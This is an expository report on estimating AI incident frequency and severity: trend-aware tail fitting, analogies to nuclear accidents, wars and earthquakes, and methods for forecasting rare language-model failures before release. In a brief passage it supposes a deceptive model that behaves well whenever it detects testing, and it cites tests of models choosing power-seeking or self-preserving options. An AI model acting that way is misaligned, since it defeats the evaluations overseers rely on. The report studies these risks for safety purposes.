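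## What happens when the technology changes during the record

AI changes faster than banking. A record of AI incidents since 2023 starts with chatbots that answered questions and ends with agents that spend money, change software and work for hours without supervision. The methods described so far mostly assume that incidents come from a stationary process, one whose rate and severity distribution stay the same. They therefore give an incident from 2023 as much weight as one from last month.

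### Use, failure rate and severity

The expected number of incidents a year that are larger than x is

amount of use × incidents per unit of use × P(X > x)

Statisticians call the amount of use "exposure". For cars they measure it in miles, for nuclear power in reactor-years, and for AI it could be queries or agent-hours. Exposure, the failure rate, and the harm per failure can each change while the other two stay the same. More people may use the same systems, the systems may fail less often per query, or a failure may do more harm, as when an agent that used to give financial advice gets access to the user's bank account.

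Doubling either use or the failure rate makes incidents of every size twice as frequent. If severity follows a power law with tail exponent α, doubling the size of every loss makes incidents above any given size 2^α times as frequent, or twice as frequent when α is 1. In that case, an analyst whose record contains only losses above a fixed threshold would see twice as many entries after any of the three changes, with the same distribution of sizes as before. Only a change in α would alter that distribution. The cause may not matter much for next year's forecast, but it does over a longer period, because use could level off while severity kept rising.

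Wider use of the technology also tends to raise the largest recorded loss, because it leads to more incidents. When α is 1, quadrupling the number of incidents quadruples the typical largest loss. A new largest loss is therefore weak evidence that incidents have become more severe.

### Dividing by use

The usual way to correct for growing use is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an AI equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile. Their incident index averages four series: entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and reported content. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending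 on access to models. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by roughly 100% a year, to 3.8 times its 2023 level, and the usage index grew by roughly 350% a year, to 19.3 times its 2023 level. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. When Trout and colleagues left out one series at a time, incidents per unit of use in 2025 ranged from 11% to 31% of the 2023 level, so no single series explains the fall.

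The index comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that employs Trout and would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual figures are too few to establish a trend, that the incident index mixes actual harm with allegations in lawsuits and misuse that a company stopped, and that several series have no data for 2023. They also suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI failures have become routine, which would lower the ratio even if the systems were no safer.

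Leaving out one series at a time can't reveal an error that most of the series share, or a change in the mix of uses. Google now runs AI on every search, for example, which adds a lot of usage and probably little risk per query. If harmless uses grow fastest, incidents per unit of use will fall even if no use has become safer.

The result depends heavily on the choice of numerator and denominator. Public incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years. But in the only comparison that takes both numbers from one company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1 times from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI may have got better at detecting violations, which would hide an improvement in safety. That is plausible, but it means neither number measures how often the system does harm.

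Trout and colleagues are more worried about severity, and they say the falling ratio of incidents to use has no bearing on the distribution of losses. They observe that the best-known case of 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims in AI search results that had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families had begun to file wrongful-death suits. With α at 1, a 3.8-fold rise in incidents would by itself make the typical largest loss 3.8 times as big, which is far less than the jump from a refund to tens of millions. But Trout and colleagues picked prominent examples, and some of the lawsuits are unresolved, so we can't use these cases to estimate how much the severity distribution has changed.

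### What happens when an analyst pools the years

Suppose an analyst has four years of data with 100 incidents in each. Losses follow a power law with α = 1, but they double in size every year, so the smallest loss is $10,000 in the first year and $80,000 in the fourth. The probability that a loss exceeds $1 million is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, 4% in the third and 8% in the fourth. If the analyst treats the 400 losses as one sample, the fitted tail will give the average of these four probabilities, 3.75%.

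| Probability that a loss exceeds $1 million | This year (the fourth) | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 8% | 16% |
| Estimate from all four years pooled | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Estimate from the fourth year only | 8% | 8% |
| Estimate from a model with the correct trend | 8% | 16% |

*Average estimates, ignoring sampling error.*

Pooling understates this year's probability by a factor of about 2.1 and next year's by about 4.3. The same factors apply to a loss of $10 million or $1 billion. A thinner tail makes the error worse, because doubling every loss then causes a larger increase in how often losses exceed a given level. With α at 2, pooling would understate this year's probability by a factor of 3 and next year's by a factor of 12.

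A goodness-of-fit test will not detect the problem. Above $80,000, the pooled losses follow an exact power law with the correct exponent, because they are a mixture of four power laws that differ only in scale. The problem is visible in the dates of the losses, since we would expect about 12 above $80,000 in the first year, 25 in the second, 50 in the third and 100 in the fourth.

The simplest correction is to use only the fourth year's losses. This removes the error in this year's estimate, but next year's estimate is still half what it should be. If losses grow continuously instead of jumping each January, some of this year's error remains too, because by the end of December the true probability is about 1.4 times the average for the year. Using only one year also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 losses, the standard error of α is 0.10, whereas it would be 0.05 with 400 losses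 from a single distribution.

Discarding old data works well for losses near the top of the record, but much less well for the catastrophes that people most want to know about, because those require more extrapolation. For a $1 million loss, shifting α by its standard error of 0.10 changes the estimated probability by about 30%, much less than the error from pooling. For a $1 billion loss, the same shift changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6, more than the factor of 2.1 by which the pooled estimate was wrong.

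An analyst can keep all 400 losses by letting the size of losses depend on time. If θ is the smallest loss in year t, the model could be

log θ = a + bt

where b is the rate of growth. In this example, the 400 losses would determine the yearly growth factor fairly well, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 2.2. With 40 losses, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. Even the narrower interval widens quickly as the analyst looks further ahead. Ten more years of growth would make losses somewhere between 400 and 2,500 times as large, and four years of data can't show whether the doubling will continue at all.

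The model could also use a measure of AI capability instead of the date, so that forecasts rise when a much more capable system comes out. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks an agent can complete by itself doubles about every four months. If losses grew in proportion, they would be eight times as large after a year. Nobody has shown that losses grow this way. Capability, use and press attention have all risen together since 2023, so a model fitted to those years cannot easily separate their effects.

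The exponent α may change as well as the scale, and a change in α is harder to detect. Suppose that α falls from 1.2 to 1.0 between two years with 100 losses each. A loss 1,000 times the threshold becomes four times as likely, but a standard test has only about a one in four chance of detecting the change in α.

### A change within months

A sudden jump can mislead even an analyst who uses only recent data. Japan's privacy regulator requires companies to report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them. It received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026 and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com. It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). An analyst who extrapolated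 from the average of April to September would have expected about 110 reports in those 16 days of October, and one who used only September would have expected about 160.

The regulator's figures do not show how many attackers used AI, though *Double Trouble* reports that many of the breaches probably involved it. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications companies. The reports are not independent, because one attack on a shared service can affect many of its customers. In November, an attack on a single Japanese data service led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies (*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, 2026). Some of the rise may therefore come from larger clusters of reports rather than more attacks.

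The 16 days of October reports make the change in frequency obvious, but it is much harder to tell whether the typical breach became more severe. Between April and mid-October, six breaches each exposed the data of more than 10 million people, and four of the six were among the October reports. October supplied about 40% of all the reports, so if severity had not changed, we would expect two or three of the six to fall there, and four or more would fall there by chance about one time in six.

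In Britain, officials took about two months to confirm a rise in AI-assisted attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen software makers fix far more weaknesses than usual but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). That sounds more like a higher rate of incidents than a new kind of incident, though larger-scale attacks could also do more damage each.

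### How long it takes to detect a change in large events

Tests for a break compare the record before and after some date. Their power depends on the number of events, so a change in the rarest events takes longest to detect.

Wars between states are a good example because the record is long. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, which began 1.91 years apart on average. If we call the deadliest quarter "large", a large war began about every 7.6 years. Suppose we want to detect a halving of that rate. We could wait about 150 years, long enough for the old rate to produce 20 large wars on average, and conclude that the rate has fallen if we count 12 or fewer. We would wrongly announce a decline about 4% of the time if the rate had not changed, and we would notice a halving about 79% of the time.

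Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, reached a similar answer with a more careful method. Clauset fitted models in which the rate of wars and the distribution of their sizes never change, then used them to simulate many alternative histories. The simulations fairly often produced long quiet periods like the one since 1945 and violent periods like the one before it. The peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a decline in war.

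Clauset's result is consistent with a moderate decline in the risk of war that the data can't yet confirm, but it limits how large the decline could have been. By the rough test above, if the rate of large wars had fallen by nine tenths in 1945, the record up to 2003 would almost certainly have shown it.

Other researchers have used different tests and found signs of change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) lists studies that place a possible break around 1950 or 1965, and one that also proposes the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* explains that whether researchers find a change can depend on which conflicts they include, which variable they analyse and what they count as a change. The number of candidate dates is a reason for caution, because a search for the date where the record before and after differs most will always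 find one. A fair test therefore has to require stronger evidence for a date found this way than for one chosen in advance.

If a type of AI failure happens once a day, the same 20-event test could probably detect a halving of its rate within three weeks. If it happens once a decade, the test would take 200 years, and the technology would have changed many times before then.

### When frequency falls and the tail grows heavier

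Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI because its operators changed their designs and procedures after accidents. Some experts argue that these changes make its accident statistics meaningless, since each accident happens at a plant somewhat different from the last. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reply that insurers routinely find stable patterns in the losses of companies that learn from their mistakes, provided the insurers test for change.

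Yearly incident counts give a misleading picture of nuclear safety because the number of reactors was growing quickly until about 1990. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found an average of 0.55 incidents a year before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, 3.6 a year between then and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. But when Wheatley and colleagues divided the number of accidents costing at least $20 million by the number of reactors in operation, they found that the rate had been falling since the 1970s. Their model fitted better with separate trends before and after Chernobyl. The rate dropped significantly around then and levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

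Severity changed at a different time and in a less reassuring way. The median cost of these accidents fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after it, but the tail became much heavier. The median alone would have made the reforms after Three Mile Island look like a success. Since 1980, costs have followed a power law with an α of about 0.55, which implies an infinite mean if nothing caps the damage. Under that fit, about one accident in nine costs more than $1 billion and one in thirty more than $10 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents in the database.

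Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety measures may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, as happened to the fire insurer in the earlier example. They also raise the possibility that operators started to report more small accidents after 1979, which could lower the median without any improvement in safety. The change in reporting is a less likely explanation for the heavy tail, because the estimated α stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as they raised the threshold from $20 million to $1 billion.

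The evidence for the change in severity is moderately strong. A test comparing 44 accidents before 1980 with 59 after gave a 1.5% probability of a difference this large if both groups came from the same distribution. The true probability of a false alarm is higher, because Wheatley and colleagues had already noticed an apparent change around 1980 in a plot of the same data. But Three Mile Island is an independent reason to expect a change at about that date. They found no further change in severity after Chernobyl.

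To estimate the current tail, they used only the accidents since 1980. Discarding the other 44 made the standard error of α about a third larger than it would have been with all 103. That loss of precision was acceptable because the older accidents looked so different and 35 years of data remained. They thought it was too early to judge whether safety had improved since Fukushima, which had happened four years before. People have used large language models widely for about that long.

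## Estimating rare failures by testing models instead of counting incidents

A developer can run an AI model a million times before release to estimate how often it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor to find out how often it melts down. These tests can produce data without harming anyone, and all the data come from the version that people are about to use.

Evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas the most popular models receive billions a day. If one query in ten million leads to a failure, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly find none, but a service that receives a billion queries a day will have about 100 failures daily. When a test of 1,000 queries finds no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow three million failures a day on that service.

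### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how likely each query was to cause one. A language model's answer to the same query varies between runs, so a query that got a safe answer may have had a small chance of getting a bad one. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call that chance the query's elicitation probability, p. A tester can measure it by sending the query many times. For one specific bad answer, the tester can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

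The next step is to convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so the cap on probabilities doesn't bend the tail. The method then assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case in extreme value theory:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

The tester fits a straight line to the ten highest scores to find a and b, then extends the line to the score that one in n queries exceeds, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

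The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's probability, p, by a constant factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line puts the one-in-100 query at 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query at 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and is forecast to shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Typical chance of a bad answer for the worst query |
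|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

*Hypothetical example. The last three rows are extrapolations.*

Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the best possible estimate of the slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of the slope. The forecast for 100,000 queries would change from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 23 if scores rose a third faster beyond the test than the line predicts, and to about 1 in 210 if they rose a third slower.

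Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, then measured it.

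The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. For comparison, a log-normal distribution fitted to −log p for all the test queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which were a poor guide to the worst ones.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in p itself was below 0.02.

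In most of these tests, only one particular sentence counted as a bad answer, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would get such an answer more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. But on the questions that need a forecast, where no test prompt had made the model prefer the bad option, both errors were larger and the gap between them was smaller, at 0.14 and 0.18.

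The deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking that directly would have been too expensive.

### Why a forecast can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real users' prompts that were labelled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

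They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the scores have an exponential tail. The forecast tends to be too low if the true tail is heavier and too high if it is lighter. The second is that the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid, and 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test of 96 layouts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. Fitting a better curve to the test scores would not help, because scores on layouts without traps contain little information about how the agent behaves among traps.

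When both assumptions hold, the forecast tends to be slightly too high because of how the method estimates the rarity of the top few scores. This bias may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, when an unbiased method would be too low about half the time. The bias is not a dependable safety margin, because its size varies with the tail and the error from missing a kind of query can easily outweigh it.

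Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model to make the forecast more accurate. The training reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They warn that the training might lower a model's risk score without making the model safer, for example by shifting failures to later parts of the reply that the score doesn't cover. They found no sign of this when they checked 8,064 longer replies from one trained model.

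### Probabilities too small to sample

Another line of research tries to estimate the probability of a failure directly, even when random testing would never produce one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token, meaning a word or piece of a word, as its next output. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. (At one in a billion, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the "true" value may itself be wrong by half.)

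Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure more common than the original distribution p does, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

P(failure) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] over all inputs x drawn from q, counting zero for inputs that cause no failure

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and the sampling distribution q makes each failing input 100,000 times more likely. The model will then fail on about 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from q. Weighting each failure by 1/100,000 to correct for the oversampling gives an estimate of 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

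Importance sampling only works if the tester can find some failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate because the outputs are effectively random. So Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to a model's internal values and extrapolating to failures they had never seen. This was better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

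The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why the group, where Wu and Hilton did this work, still wants methods that can estimate risk without finding failures. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it detected that it was being tested. If a catastrophic action required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, the tester could multiply the probabilities and get 10^−40 without ever seeing the action. That calculation assumes the features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1 in 100. The group had not yet outperformed importance sampling, and it did not know how to build the detector needed to recognise a catastrophic action.

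Several 2026 papers extend this work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues) keep the query fixed and study how the model's answers vary. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu) applies new methods to Wu and Hilton's problem.

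| Study | What is estimated | What the estimates were checked against | Smallest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance that a given query gets a harmful answer | 10,000 answers to each query | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Chance that given words, or profane text, appear in an answer | Mostly values calculated from the model's next-token probabilities | About 1 in a billion |
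| Parulekar and Liu | Chance that a random input produces a given token | Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion inputs | About 1 in a billion |

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer by sampling answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting them. The method needs about 500 answers to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. Testing each request only once can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For one request, the estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, though 10,000 answers are far too few to confirm the lower figure.

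Yang and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities by choosing events whose true probabilities were known. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by random sampling would have taken about 100 billion runs. For their simplest events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were mostly harmless words. Researchers have no similar way to find the true probability of realistic failures, such as an agent deleting a company's database.

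Without a known answer to check against, an importance-sampling estimate can look precise and still be far too low. If a model can fail in ten ways and the altered version fails in only one of them, repeated estimates may agree closely while missing most of the probability of failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) partly guards against this by drawing some inputs from the original distribution. If a tenth of the inputs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed ten, so one unexpected failure can't dominate the result. But a very rare kind of failure may still not appear in the sample.

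Adaptive sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Parulekar and Liu start with a set of the model's internal states, keep those closest to producing the target token, generate variations on them and repeat. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each stage, so if one in ten pass each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to partly written answers. It leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to those that seem more likely to end in the failure.

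Which method is best depends partly on how we score mistakes. Wu and Hilton's measure of error was

true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero, lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is, and still rewards an honest estimate. When both kinds of error counted about equally, their estimation method did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, so someone checking for catastrophic failures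 might reasonably prefer it.

### Tests on larger, more recent models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied staged sampling to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' answers. They estimated the probability that an answer exceeds a given length, since very long answers waste computing power. This is an exceedance probability, like those for losses, and they could estimate it with as few as 200 queries. But their queries are strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, and the result changes if a different model generates them. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models, and say the figures don't measure how often such long answers occur in real use.

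OpenAI has used real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers took conversations with an older model, removed its reply, had the new model write one, and counted the bad replies. They used about 1.3 million conversations and finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real usage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The forecast rates were strongly correlated with the measured ones (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Forecasts that were all ten times too low could have the same r, so the correlation does not rule out a consistent bias, and the researchers think their method has some.

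This test is the most realistic of the group, but the behaviours it can measure are the least rare. It cannot measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, according to the blog post *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times a day.

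### From a failure rate to an amount of harm

How often large incidents happen depends on use, failure rate and severity. Testing can estimate the failure rate, but it provides much less information about severity, which depends on who receives the output, what an agent has access to and how quickly someone notices the failure.

Suppose tests correctly show that an agent deletes a customer's data once in 100 million runs. With a billion runs a day, that is about 3,650 deletions a year. If the median loss is $10,000, a loss above $10 million will happen about once in 47 years under the power law in this report's first table, but about once in 63,000 years under the log-normal in that table. A more precise failure rate would not help us choose between the two distributions.

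The tail that Jones and colleagues extrapolate describes how likely the worst query is to get a bad answer, not how much harm that answer would do. The query most likely to get a bad answer may not be the one whose answer would do the most damage. Similarly, the toxicity scores in Zhou's experiments did not measure injury or loss.

A tester could try to measure damage by letting an agent act in a simulated company, but OpenAI's researchers describe tool use as the hardest case to simulate. An agent's behaviour depends on files, network services and the results of its earlier actions. Tests that examine one query at a time also miss failures involving many agents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

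Even the estimated failure rate depends on how accurately the judge identifies failures. If a behaviour happens once in a million answers and an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the judge will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

### When the queries or the model change

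Each of these estimates applies to a particular distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. If one ordinary query in 100 million causes a failure, an attacker who finds such a query can send it a thousand times or publish it, and the failure rate under ordinary use then no longer describes the risk.

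Honest users change their behaviour too, especially when a new model can do more. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be as similar as we like by standard measures and still have arbitrarily different extremes in a large enough deployment. Showing that a test closely resembles past use is therefore not enough to establish that it covers the worst cases.

Each new model also needs a new estimate. OpenAI's simulation gave a better forecast than the previous model's rate in only three of the nine categories where a behaviour's rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between models, but in eight of the eleven where it changed more. The previous model's rate is therefore a good guide when the rate has changed little, but a developer cannot know how much it has changed without testing the new model. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation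 probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive, which would also help detect changes in how people use the model.

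## Whether data can show that a harm has an upper limit

Testing and incident records can help to estimate how often AI systems fail. Relying on trial and error also requires that no single failure does more harm than a society can absorb, which is a claim about the largest event that could ever happen. One event is enough to refute such a claim. In 1995 the Dutch meteorological institute estimated that gas extraction in the province of Groningen could cause earthquakes of magnitude 3.3 at most. It raised the figure to 3.8 in 1998, and in 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 exceeded the first estimate and damaged buildings, as Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues recount in *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017). Smaller earthquakes could not have proved the first estimate right, because a record of them is compatible with a limit just above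 the largest and also with a much higher one.

### Why a record cannot prove a limit

Suppose that no loss from some process can exceed $1 million. A second process is identical except that one loss in 10,000 is a loss of $1 trillion. The probability that 1,000 losses from the second process include none of the huge ones is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

When that happens, the record looks exactly like one from the first process, so no analysis can show which process produced it. Yet the second process has a mean loss of at least $100 million, a hundred times the largest possible loss from the first.

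A longer record does not remove the problem. If the huge loss has probability ε, a record of n losses contains none with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is close to 100% for any n if ε is small enough. For example, a record of a million losses has a 90% chance of not including a one-in-10-million loss. But a record does limit how common larger losses can be. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that losses larger than any on record make up less than about 3/n of all losses.

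No general-purpose formula for an upper limit can be useful. If a formula must give a value at or above the true maximum at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution, it must return "infinity" at least 95% of the time. Otherwise, we could add to the distribution a possible loss larger than the formula's usual finite answers, but so improbable that it would almost never appear in the data. The formula's answers would then hardly ever change, and they would fall below the new maximum more than 5% of the time.

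### What the theorems cover

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a result of this kind about the mean in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) sets out the proof. The theorem applies to any family of distributions that meets three conditions: every member has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member.

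Suppose an analyst tests whether the mean has a particular value, using a test that rejects the value at most 5% of the time when it is correct. The theorem implies that the test also rejects the value at most 5% of the time when it is wrong, so the analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty. This is true for any finite sample, even if the analyst decides when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far.

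Chen adds that the argument extends to the endpoint. For any rule that calculates a finite upper limit from the data, there are distributions for which the limit will almost always be too low.

The theorem does not apply if the analyst has some other reason to exclude part of the family. For example, if an incident cannot kill more than 8 billion people, the analyst can calculate a valid upper limit on the mean, but it may be too high to be useful. After 1,000 incidents without a death, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance that an incident kills everyone, and so an upper limit of 24 million on the mean number of deaths. The theorem also does not apply if the analyst assumes a particular type of curve, such as a power law that stops at an unknown size, because a mixture of two such curves is generally not a curve of the same type.

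Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, describes what data can establish without such assumptions. For example, an analyst can find all the distributions close enough to the data to be plausible, take the smallest number of peaks any of them has, and say with 95% confidence that the true distribution has at least that many. The analyst generally cannot set a maximum, because another peak may be too small to show up in the sample. Data similarly limit the endpoint in only one direction. It must be at least as large as the largest loss on record, but without further assumptions it could be any amount larger.

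### The largest possible earthquake

Engineers designing dams and nuclear plants want to know the largest earthquake that could strike the site. In *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014) asked whether earthquake records could distinguish between two proposed maximums. They assumed that magnitudes are independent and follow the Gutenberg–Richter law up to a maximum. Under this law, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Each unit also means about 32 times as much energy, so the energies follow a truncated power law with α of about 2/3.

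Under this assumption, changing the maximum does not change the relative probabilities of the earthquakes below it. The only useful information in the record is therefore the number of earthquakes and the size of the largest one. The best possible test rejects a proposed limit M if the largest recorded earthquake is above a critical magnitude slightly below M. Holschneider and colleagues chose this critical magnitude so that the test would wrongly reject a correct limit 5% of the time. Such an error might lead people to spend money on unnecessary protection.

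The more dangerous error is to accept M when larger earthquakes are possible. If there is no limit at all, the probability of this error is

0.95 × [1 − 10^(−b(M − m₀))]^n

where n is the number of earthquakes above magnitude m₀, and b describes how quickly they become rarer (b = 1 means ten times rarer per unit).

Japan has some of the best earthquake data in the world. Its record contains 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 between 684 and 2012, the largest being the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011. With b at 0.92 and a proposed limit of 9.0, the probability of the dangerous error is 7%. It rises to 12% if b is 0.97 and falls to 3% if b is 0.87. These figures are for the easiest comparison, between a limit of 9.0 and no limit. If the true maximum were 9.5, the probability would be about 17%, according to the corresponding formula.

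A 7% error rate would be acceptable in many fields, but Holschneider and colleagues want about 1 in 10,000 for critical facilities. With the Japanese data, a test that strict would also reject a correct limit more than 99% of the time, so in practice engineers would always have to plan for the larger earthquake. Getting both error rates low enough would require about 90 earthquakes within one magnitude unit of the proposed limit, and Japan has had 35.

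The test does not reject an infinite maximum at the usual 95% level, even though an infinite maximum is physically absurd. For Japan, the test gives no finite upper limit on the maximum at any confidence level above about 93%.

This result depends heavily on the magnitude threshold. With b at 0.92, only about 20 of the 180 earthquakes should have been above magnitude 8, but 35 were, probably because many of the smaller ones in early centuries left no record. If we raise the threshold by one unit and apply the same formulas only to the 35, the dangerous error falls from 7% to 1%, and the 95% upper limit changes from infinite to about 9.5. Large earthquakes are harder to miss, which is a reason to prefer the higher threshold. But nobody measured the early ones with instruments, so their magnitudes are uncertain.

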